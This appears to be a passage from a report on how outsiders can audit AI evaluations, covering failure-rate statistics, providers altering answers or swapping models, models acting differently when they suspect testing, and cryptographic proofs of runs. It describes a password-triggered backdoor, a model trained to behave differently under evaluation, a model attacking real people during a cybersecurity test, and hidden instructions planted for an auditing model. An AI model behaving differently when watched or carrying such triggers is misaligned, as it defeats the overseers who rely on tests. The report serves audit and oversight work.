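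With 400 requests, both presumptions also lead to many mistakes. A system with a true failure rate of 6% produces 24 or more failures only about 53% of the time, so an auditor who presumes compliance would clear it nearly half the time. A system with a true rate of 3% produces nine or fewer failures only about 24% of the time, so an auditor who presumes noncompliance would usually fail it. More data would narrow the disputed range. If the model had failed on 120 of 4,000 requests, also 3%, the developer would have met the burden of proof.

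The same observation can count for or against a system, depending on which hypotheses are compared. One failure in 520 requests refutes the claim that the system never fails, but it is about seven times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Kaur claims that a clean result on 520 prompts can provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. That figure comes from comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, where both results favour the lower rate, so it doesn't mean that a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the system.

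Repeating an audit weakens its guarantee, just as testing many settings raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a non-compliant system has a 5% chance of passing and the developer may retake a failed audit with new requests. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%, so an auditor should report every attempt.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

Under certain conditions, a finite set of queries can prove that a system behaves correctly on infinitely many inputs. The classical results concern finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state. The tester's specification is itself such a machine, and the tester wants to know whether a black box always gives the same outputs as the specification.

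Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can show that a black box meets its specification. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that if the longest test has *N* inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for the first *N* and differently afterwards. The tester therefore has to assume a limit on how many states the black box has. Edward Moore developed this idea in 1956 and Frederick Hennie in 1964. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow later independently found a practical procedure, which testers call the W-method.

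*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) describes how the W-method builds each test from three parts. The tester first sends inputs that bring the specification to a chosen state, then up to *k* + 1 arbitrary inputs, where *k* is the number of extra states the black box might have, and finally a sequence of inputs whose outputs distinguish the states. If the black box passes every such test and has at most *k* more states than the specification, the two are equivalent.

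A turnstile, which Vaandrager and Melse also use as an example, needs only two states. In a simple version, it starts locked, and a coin unlocks it without any visible response. Pushing the bar gives "locked" if the turnstile is locked, but if it is unlocked, the push gives "free", lets one person through and locks it again. Inserting a coin while it is unlocked has no effect.

One push distinguishes the two states, because the response is either "locked" or "free". If the black box has at most two states (*k* = 0), the W-method reduces to three tests, each starting from a reset:

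| Inputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Push, push | Locked, locked |
| Coin, coin, push | None, none, free |
| Coin, push, push | None, free, locked |

Suppose a black box passes all three tests. It outputs "locked" when pushed at the start and "free" when pushed after a coin, so it has at least two states, and by assumption it has no more. Each state can receive a coin or a push, which makes four cases. The tests cover all four, and a final push after each one shows which state the machine has moved to. All the outputs and moves match the specification, so the black box will respond correctly to any sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

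The proof fails if the black box can have a third state. For example, a turnstile that remembers up to two coins passes all three tests, but after two coins and two pushes it gives "free" twice, when the second response should be "locked". Allowing for one extra state doubles the number of tests to six, and one of the six catches this fault. Each further state doubles the number again, so 20 extra states would require about 3.1 million tests.

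Vaandrager and Melse write that for a black box there is typically "no sensible way" to put a small limit on the number of states, since one extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double it. They partly address this by proving that the W-method also catches faults in a much larger class of machines. These may have a huge number of extra states, as long as each lies within *k* inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. The coin-counting turnstile belongs to this class with *k* = 1. To rely on this result, a tester must still assume that the box's internal states meet this condition.

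The known limits are useless for a language model. A model with a fixed context window and deterministic replies is technically a finite-state machine whose state is the conversation so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations. The model may treat many of them alike, but nobody can establish from its replies how many it treats differently. Each extra state also multiplies the number of tests by the number of possible inputs, which is two for the turnstile and 100,000 for a model that reads one token at a time.

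The method also requires a specification in the form of a machine that gives the correct output for every sequence of inputs, and no such machine exists for "helpful and harmless". Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic machines, which may have several possible next states, but their version still needs a machine as its specification. An auditor might use these methods on a small, deterministic part of a product, such as a login procedure or a rule that locks an account after three violations.

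### Rates, rare failures and causes

Queries work well for estimating average rates. If the 400 invented requests are a random sample, the 12 failures imply a true failure rate between about 1.6% and 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The interval would be nearly the same width whether users send a million requests or a billion, so an outsider can audit even a very large service this way.

Differences between groups are also measurable, though small ones take many queries. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 matched pairs of medical questions that differ only in the patient's nationality, and the two replies get different verdicts in 6% of the pairs. The auditor can estimate the difference between the two groups' rates to within about 1.5 percentage points. Differences between rates of rare failures are harder to detect. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models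 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% for a single model takes only 299 clean queries.

A failure can be important even when its average rate is practically zero. Moore's early work included machines that behave like combination locks, responding differently only after one exact sequence of inputs. Suppose someone trains a model to drop its safeguards whenever a message contains a secret password of 12 random letters. There are about 95 million billion possible passwords, so three million random guesses would almost certainly miss it. The auditor could correctly report a failure rate below one in a million for random requests, but anyone who knew the password could make the model fail every time.

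Queries can show that changing an input changes the reply, but they don't identify the mechanism. If the model gives full answers less often when a question mentions one nationality, comparing pairs of questions that differ only in that mention can establish that it causes the drop. As with refusals, the auditor can't tell whether the training, a hidden instruction or a filter is responsible, and each would need a different repair. Cen and Alur acknowledge that a hypothesis test doesn't necessarily reveal how a provider could correct a problem, and that black-box audits can't establish what the developers intended.

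## Systems and providers that behave differently under audit

The limits on failure rates in the previous section hold only if the system answers an auditor as it answers anyone else. Suppose the auditor of the invented refusal test sends the 400 requests twice, once through a channel the provider set up for the audit and once through ordinary customer accounts. The model refuses 388 requests on the audit channel and 366 on the customer accounts. It refuses 26 requests only on the audit channel and 4 only on the customer accounts. A paired test gives z ≈ 4.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

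The provider may have altered some answers for the audit or served a different model on one of the channels, or the model may have responded to signs of testing. The replies alone don't show which happened.

### Answers altered for the audit

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. According to the report, Meta monitored the regulators' search terms and deleted the ads that those searches would find, which gave a false impression of how well it was filtering scams.

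A provider may need to alter very few answers to change an audit's result. Godinot and colleagues study fairness audits of systems that answer yes or no, such as one that predicts whether borrowers will default. The auditor compares the share of "yes" answers in two groups and fails the system if the gap is larger than a tolerance ε. If the true gap is *d* and the smaller group has *s* members, the provider has to change at least (*d* − ε) × *s* answers to pass. With 400 people split equally between the groups, changing two answers can hide a gap that is one percentage point over the tolerance.

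The auditor can mix in hidden check queries, whose unaltered answers the auditor already knows. The chance that at least one of them exposes the alteration is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

Here *n* is the number of queries, *m* the number of altered answers, *k* the number of check queries, and *q* the chance that the provider can't tell a check query from the others. Suppose the provider alters 50 of 1,000 answers and the auditor has hidden 40 check queries perfectly (*q* = 1). Each check query has a 5% chance of having its answer altered, so the chance that none of the 40 is altered is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the auditor detects the alteration about 87% of the time. If the provider could recognise half of the check queries (*q* = 0.5), detection would fall to 64%. If it altered only 2 of 400 answers, the auditor would detect the alteration only 18% of the time, even with 40 perfectly hidden check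 queries.

The formula assumes that the auditor knows what the system would have answered without interference. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these reference answers from people or from the provider's public service. People can supply correct answers, but even an honest system may answer incorrectly. In one of their experiments, the unaltered model was right only 66% of the time. Answers from the public service are a better reference because they are what ordinary users receive. A language model's replies vary, so the auditor has to compare rates over repeated queries.

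### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that hides all of the auditor's choices:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The provider runs its system on all of them, stores the answers and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored file.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the inputs and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in a database without revealing to its owner which entry it is.

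The provider therefore can't tailor its answers to the sample. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which protects the provider's business secrets. Retrieval takes about 0.12 seconds per query for a one-gibibyte database.

Godinot and colleagues calculated, for seven cases, how often an auditor with 50 check queries would catch a provider trying to hide half of its unfairness.

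| Predictions and groups compared | Altered, ordinary audit | Altered, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is probably overstated. Detection depends on the share of altered answers, and enlarging the set doesn't raise that share. The share doubles in the table because the calculation assumes the provider erases the whole gap to guard against an unlucky sample. The theorem behind the calculation gives a number of changes sufficient to pass with a chosen probability, although the paper also describes that number as a lower bound. A provider might pass with fewer changes, and the auditor would then be less likely to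 catch it.

The protocol also needs a regulator who can compel the provider to take part and a candidate set that resembles real use. Both sides know that set, so a provider can still treat all of it specially, as Godinot and colleagues acknowledge. The fingerprint shows that the stored answers haven't changed, but not that they came from the system customers use.

### A different model under the same name

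A provider can mislead an auditor by running a different model, even if it returns every answer unaltered. It may do this for an ordinary commercial reason, such as the overloaded servers that Brundage and colleagues describe.

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model a provider claims to serve can test whether the provider has substituted a different one. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the copy, collects several replies from each, and measures how much the two sets of replies differ. The auditor then pools the replies and repeatedly splits them at random to see how large a difference chance alone produces. If the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. When the sources are the same, the test wrongly reports a difference about 5% of the time.

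Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed tests of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes to the model. They examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had served the released weights, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two such findings on average.

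Partial substitution is much harder to detect than complete replacement. Suppose the named model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a complete replacement, the auditor needs about 90 replies from the service and 90 from a trusted copy of the named model. If the service sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the service's rate of "yes" answers is 68%, and the auditor needs about 8,400 replies from each. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, likewise found that tests based only on text are weak against subtle substitutions.

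For most commercial models, only the provider has the weights, so an outside auditor has no trusted copy to compare with the service. The auditor can compare saved replies with later ones, but this can show only that the service changed, not which version was the named model. Even with a trusted copy, a difference in replies might come from a hidden instruction or another inference setting rather than different weights.

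### What passing a test identifies

An honest provider may run the right model and still get unrepresentative results, because the model may behave differently when there are signs of testing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what a test can show in that case. It uses these definitions:

- A *history* is a sequence of inputs and the model's replies to them.
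- An *evaluation regime* *E* is a test procedure. It can produce only a finite set of histories, *H*ᴱ.
- The *signal* *Z* is any information available to the model that correlates with testing, such as a typical phrase in the instructions.
- A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how the model would behave in every situation. Each hypothesis has a *policy*, which gives the probability of every possible reply after a given history and a given value of the signal.

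The theorem assumes that the auditor sees only histories in *H*ᴱ, that policies may depend on the signal, and that there are two hypotheses whose policies agree everywhere in the test but diverge outside it. No test using regime *E* can then tell the two hypotheses apart. Passing shows only that the system has one of the policies that agree under test, some of which may produce bad behavior elsewhere.

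This follows from the probability of any particular test record, which depends on how the auditor chooses inputs, how the model replies, and which values of the signal occur during testing. The auditor's choices and the signal follow the same rules under both hypotheses, and the replies have the same probabilities by assumption. Each record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does any score computed from the records. Repeating the test any number of times doesn't help the auditor tell the two hypotheses apart.

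Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.4%.

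### How much the theorem rules out

The proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that two hypotheses agree in the test and diverge elsewhere. It also works without the signal, since any finite test leaves some inputs untried. Feng and Stiller's proof about certifying a list relies on the same fact. The signal makes the problem worse because a model could use it to answer the *same* request safely in a test and unsafely in use, so trying every possible request would not be enough.

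Santos-Grueiro also shows that a real language model can have such a policy. Santos-Grueiro trained a small version of Llama to output one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It chose correctly on every unseen prompt. But when the announcements were reworded, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and usually gave no valid label. The policy was tied to particular wording, so an auditor who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how often such policies arise by accident.

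Tests remain informative under the theorem. A pass still rules out every policy that would have failed, and a failure is still a failure. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of reply, and *I* is how much information the signal carries about whether the model is being tested. The formula measures information in nats, a unit like the bit but based on natural logarithms, and treats testing and use as equally likely beforehand. If *I* is 0.005 nats, even the best possible guesser would tell testing from use correctly at most 55% of the time, and *V* could be at most 0.1. A model that refused 97% of requests in testing would then have to refuse at least 87% in use.

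Weakening the signal that distinguishes tests from real use makes a test more representative. In practice, an auditor can't calculate this limit, because the signal includes everything the model can observe, even the content of the requests. The model may still be able to distinguish test conversations from real ones when the auditor can't.

### How often models suspect a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also reports this finding.

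Other measurements are much lower, partly because they count different things. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. A model that mentions tests less often does not necessarily recognise them less often. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

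In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses a measure from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to what the model did. The judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. An outsider with only black-box access couldn't reproduce this measurement. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

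### Suspecting a test and acting on it

The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour in 96% of cases, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. The figure also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often with ordinary customers.

Comparing a model's responses with and without suspicion of a test wouldn't show whether the suspicion changes its behavior. A blatantly harmful request may make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't cause the refusal. To measure the effect of suspicion, an auditor has to change the signs of testing while keeping the task the same.

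peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. One added line, which described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and it tested one obvious cue on one task, but it suggests that two versions of a model can respond very differently to the same sign of testing.

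In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that reducing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. A safety test that a model recognises could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports the opposite bias. It compares how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between evaluations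 and real work was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. So an auditor who learns only that a model suspected a test can't assume that its score is too high.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't excuse a failure. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

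### Making a test harder to recognise

Realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes tests of a new model that start from real conversations with a recently deployed one, with identifying details removed. Outsiders usually don't have such conversations, but they can write requests in the style of ordinary users, spread them over time and send them from accounts the provider doesn't associate with the audit, if the law and the terms of service allow it. Unannounced queries also make it harder for a provider to give the auditor special treatment.

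It is hard to verify that a test is realistic because the way people use a model changes. A comment in the online discussion of *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* gives the example of test designers forgetting to include dates a year in the future. Such a test could closely match today's conversations but differ from next year's in a way that a model can detect. Monitoring real use avoids much of this problem, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. An outsider needs the provider's records to do this monitoring, and has to trust that they are complete.

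## Proving that the stated run took place

Suppose the auditor of the invented refusal test has rebuilt the evaluation, tested the grader and queried the model, and every result fits the reported 97.0%. The developer might still never have run the test on that model. It could have tested a different model with the same score, or made up a plausible number. The specification can't show that the run happened, and new queries show only how the model behaves now. Log files are also weak evidence, because the developer can write them afterwards.

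Several technical remedies can supply better evidence. The fastest adds almost no computing time, while the slowest can take minutes for a single answer.

### Commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, like the content digests that identify environment images. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters, and nobody has publicly found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore commit to a file without revealing it:

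1. Before the run, the developer puts the specification, the 400 requests, the inference settings, the grader's code and a hash of the model's weights into one file, and adds a long random string.
2. The developer publishes the file's hash in a place that records the date and doesn't allow later changes.
3. The developer runs the evaluation and publishes the score.
4. The developer shows the file to the auditor, who computes its hash and compares it with the published one.

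If the two hashes match, the file existed by that date and nobody has changed it since. The developer can't have rewritten the scoring rule or removed difficult requests from the file after seeing the replies. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, if the only secret were seven settings with two options each, anyone could hash all 128 versions and see which one matched.

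A matching hash doesn't show that the developer used the file or ran anything. It also isn't evidence of the file's quality, because a file with errors can match its hash too.

A developer can also make several commitments and open only the one with the best score. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 95%, and the developer commits to ten random sets of 400 requests and runs them all. The best of the ten scores would be about 96.7% on average. A public registry that accepted only one commitment per model and evaluation would prevent this.

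Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, consider what commitments can add to black-box tests of watermarks, the hidden signals that mark text, images or sound as AI-generated. Black-box tests can measure how often a detector finds the watermark, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether the watermark survives editing. They can't establish that the watermark's strength, detection threshold and secret key match the certified ones. According to Nemecek and colleagues, commitments close most of this gap. The provider publishes a hash of the parameters at certification and attests to it again at each audit, so the auditor can compare the two without seeing the parameters.

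The second attestation is the weak point because a provider could repeat the certified hash while running different parameters. The comparison is useful only if someone or something the auditor trusts computes the hash from the running system.

### Accredited laboratories

Nemecek and colleagues recommend checking what commitments leave unproven with the model that NIST uses for encryption products, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. The vendor gives its implementation to an accredited private laboratory under a non-disclosure agreement and pays for the test. The laboratory tests the product against a published standard, NIST validates the result, and only the result enters a public registry. Neither the regulator nor the public sees the vendor's internals. NIST can't compel anyone to take part, but government purchasing rules give vendors a strong reason to.

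A laboratory could load the developer's weights, run the reference implementation on the committed requests and check the reported score. Readers would then rely on the laboratory's competence and independence instead of the developer's word. The laboratory would need a specification complete enough to test against, which many benchmarks lack.

Its finding would also apply only to the system it received. Nemecek and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years before outside researchers measured their emissions on the road.

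### Attested execution

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. This process, called remote attestation, connects a commitment to an actual run.

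*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for running AI evaluations inside a hardware enclave. The auditor sends the enclave encrypted test code and test items, and the provider sends it the encrypted model, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, code and items to the result. This statement goes into a public log. After the audit, users can receive a similar statement with each reply, which shows that the reply came from the audited model.

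The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Those enclaves had no graphics processor, so the model was slow.

| | In the enclave | On an ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 fits a comparison between an ordinary processor without an enclave and the graphics processor.) If the invented refusal test used 120,000 tokens, it would still cost only $7 and take about 18 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

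The difference in accuracy matters more. To fit the model into the enclave, they compressed its weights to four bits each. Their protocol can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one. They suggest that a provider could then deploy the full model and treat the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. But the attestation proves only where the compressed model came from. Their scores differ by 7.5 points, partly because of the compression, so a provider would have to show separately that a result carries over to the full model.

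All of this depends on trusting the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. If the maker misused its signing key or let it leak, a false statement could look genuine. Researchers have also found attacks on such hardware. Attestations identify the software version, so users can stop accepting versions with known flaws. A developer could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let readers choose which attestation to trust, but then a break in any one enclave would expose the model and the test items.

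*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes running a language model inside an enclave, where it reads private code and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. The files' hashes and every exchange go into a signed record, which prevents the code's owner from changing a file during the audit. An auditor of the invented test could ask whether the grader counts empty replies as refusals.

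Rowstron tested the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers. When the questioner had the wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not implement it. It also detected a real mismatch, in which a draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on queries that the code did not yet contain. Its answers to questions of judgement, such as whether the code was of production quality, were less stable. For three such questions that did not depend on the paper, 18 of the 63 answers changed between the two runs.

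These tests only emulated the secure hardware, and the system sent the code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, outside any enclave. The code's owner could also hide instructions to the language model in a file. The signed record would preserve the evidence, but the owner might still get a favourable verdict. Even a correct verdict is about the code, not the run, so an auditor would have to combine this method with an attested run to support a score.

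### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can prove that they have weights matching a published hash, and that those weights give a particular output for a particular input, without revealing the weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

The provider rewrites the model's computation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. It then runs the model and produces a short proof that its secret numbers satisfy every equation and that the weights match the published hash. If the provider had changed the output or used other weights, at least one equation would fail, and the cryptography makes it practically impossible to construct a valid proof in that case.

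Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a method of checking a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose that the input is a column containing 3 and 5, and the weights are a row containing 2 and 4. Their product has four entries, 6, 12, 10 and 20. For any number *z*,

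6 + 12*z* + 10*z*² + 20*z*³ = (3 + 5*z*²)(2 + 4*z*)

If *z* = 10, both sides equal 21,126. If the provider had claimed 19 instead of 20, the left side would be 20,126 and the check would fail. A false product can match for only a few values of *z*, so it will almost never pass if *z* is chosen at random from an enormous range. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the number of constraints to prove falls from roughly a billion to roughly two million. The identity only reduces the work, and the proof system around it keeps the weights hidden.

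*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extended such proofs from single outputs to whole evaluations. The provider proves that the model produced each output on the test set and publishes the proofs together, so that anyone can calculate the score. A provider that wants to hide the outputs can add another proof that covers only the score. This extra proof is fairly simple for a multiple-choice test, where it covers comparing each answer with a key, but much harder for a programming test, where it also has to cover running the generated code. If a language model grades the answers, the provider must also prove the grader's computations.

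Proving has become much faster, but it remains slow for large models.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove one inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes, measured |
| NanoZK, 2026 | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 14 minutes, projected |
| zkLLM, tested in 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes, measured |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. The first row is from South and colleagues. The second is from Wang's *NanoZK* (2026), which measured complete model layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2 Small's width and projected the rest. The third was measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), where checking the finished proof took 2.4 seconds.

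Some designs target larger models. The 2025 system that uses the matrix check is meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers configurations of up to 13 billion parameters, but it proves training rather than evaluation, and its reported times are sums of separate measurements for each operation.

At zkLLM's speed, making one proof for each of the 400 invented requests would take about 43 hours in total. South and colleagues make a separate proof for every token. At the same speed per proof, 400 replies of 300 tokens each would take almost 18 months on one machine, though many machines could share the work.

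The provider can also reply first and prove a reply later, only if someone asks. At one proof per reply, proving 40 of the 400 replies in the hypothetical example would take a little over four hours. If the auditor picked those 40 at random after the developer had published all the replies, the auditor would probably catch a developer that had faked 5% of the 400, just as with hidden check queries.

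*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces proving time much further by giving up some secrecy. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. The auditor sees a small part of the model and checks only that part of the computation.

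The model in the proof also differs slightly from the one customers use. Proofs need whole numbers, so the provider has to round the weights and replace some functions with tables of precomputed values. In *NanoZK*, the tables had almost no effect on how well the tested models predicted text. Rounding can still change an occasional token, and South and colleagues accept a match within stated bounds. If the evaluation draws tokens at random, the developer also has to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise, it could keep drawing until it got a reply it liked.

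### Checking a rate with the developer's help

An auditor may care less about the original run than about whether the model has the claimed rate. The auditor could measure the rate without the developer's help, but a precise estimate requires generating and grading many replies. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to a developer it doesn't trust.

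The auditor first chooses two tolerances. If the true rate is within ε_c of the claim, the auditor should accept the claim, and if it is more than ε_f away, the auditor should reject it. The gap between them is

*g* = ε_f − ε_c

For the claimed refusal rate of 97%, ε_c could be 0.5 percentage points and ε_f 1.5 points, which makes *g* = 0.01. The auditor should usually accept if the true rate is between 96.5% and 97.5%, and usually reject if it is below 95.5% or above 98.5%. Between those ranges, the auditor may give either verdict.

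In the simplest version of the method, the auditor and the developer proceed as follows:

1. The auditor draws a large random sample of requests and sends it to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a verdict for each.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of the verdicts is too far from the claimed rate.
4. The auditor picks a few of the requests at random, evaluates them independently and rejects the claim if any verdict differs.

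To make a claim that should fail look acceptable, the developer must falsify at least *g*/4 of the verdicts, unless the sample is unusually unrepresentative. Each spot check then has at least a *g*/4 chance of finding a false verdict. The auditor therefore needs a number of checks proportional to 1/*g*, while the number of evaluations needed without help is generally proportional to 1/*g*².

For *g* = 0.01, 1/*g* is 100 and 1/*g*² is 10,000, but the audit needs more spot checks and requests than that because the numbers also depend on the accepted risk of error. Couteau and colleagues set the sample size at 8 ln(2/δ)/*g*², where δ is the risk allowed at each of two steps, sampling and checking. With δ = 2.5%, for a total risk of 5%, the sample has about 351,000 requests. The auditor needs about 1,500 spot checks, because 0.9975¹⁴⁷⁴ is about 2.5%. The table compares these figures with ordinary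 sampling at the same total risk.

| Evaluations for *g* = 0.01 | Claimed rate near 50% | Claimed rate of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| By an auditor working alone | 27,000 | 4,700 |
| By an auditor with the developer's help | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| By the developer | 351,000 | 351,000 |

The auditor's work falls by a factor of 18 when the rate is near 50%, but only by a factor of about three at 97%, because rates close to 0 or 100% vary less from sample to sample and are easier to estimate. The saving grows as *g* shrinks. The developer's workload is large partly because it is calculated with a cautious formula.

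The method reduces the number of evaluations but not the number of requests, so an auditor who uses requests from real users still has to collect the whole sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction can reduce the sample size below the order of 1/*g*² unless the rates involved are close to 0 or 100%.

A public program that generates requests from random numbers removes this burden. The developer and the auditor first fix the model, the program and the scoring rule, then take the random numbers from a later public event, such as a lottery draw. The developer evaluates the resulting requests once, and any number of auditors can spot-check the results. But the conclusion applies only to generated requests. If the probability of some kind of request differs by up to three percentage points between the program and real use, the failure rate may also differ by up to three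 points. The method cannot measure that difference.

Spot checks also require the developer and the auditor to grade almost identically. Couteau and colleagues use a more tolerant version for graders who sometimes disagree honestly, but it works only if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. For *g* = 0.01, the two graders must differ on fewer than one reply in 200. Replies that vary from run to run create a similar problem. The model must stay fixed throughout, because a developer who could change it after seeing the requests might train it to pass.

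### What each remedy proves

A verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", as South and colleagues write, and none of these remedies shows that the specification measures the right thing.

| Remedy | What it proves | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The specification, items and settings existed by a certain date and have not changed | A reliable date and a secure hash function |
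| Accredited laboratory | Outside specialists tested the implementation and found that it met the standard | The laboratory's competence and independence |
| Attested execution | Code with a given hash ran on a model and items with given hashes and produced the stated result | The hardware maker and the security of its chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights with a given hash produce the stated outputs or score on the stated items | The cryptography and an accurate whole-number version of the model |
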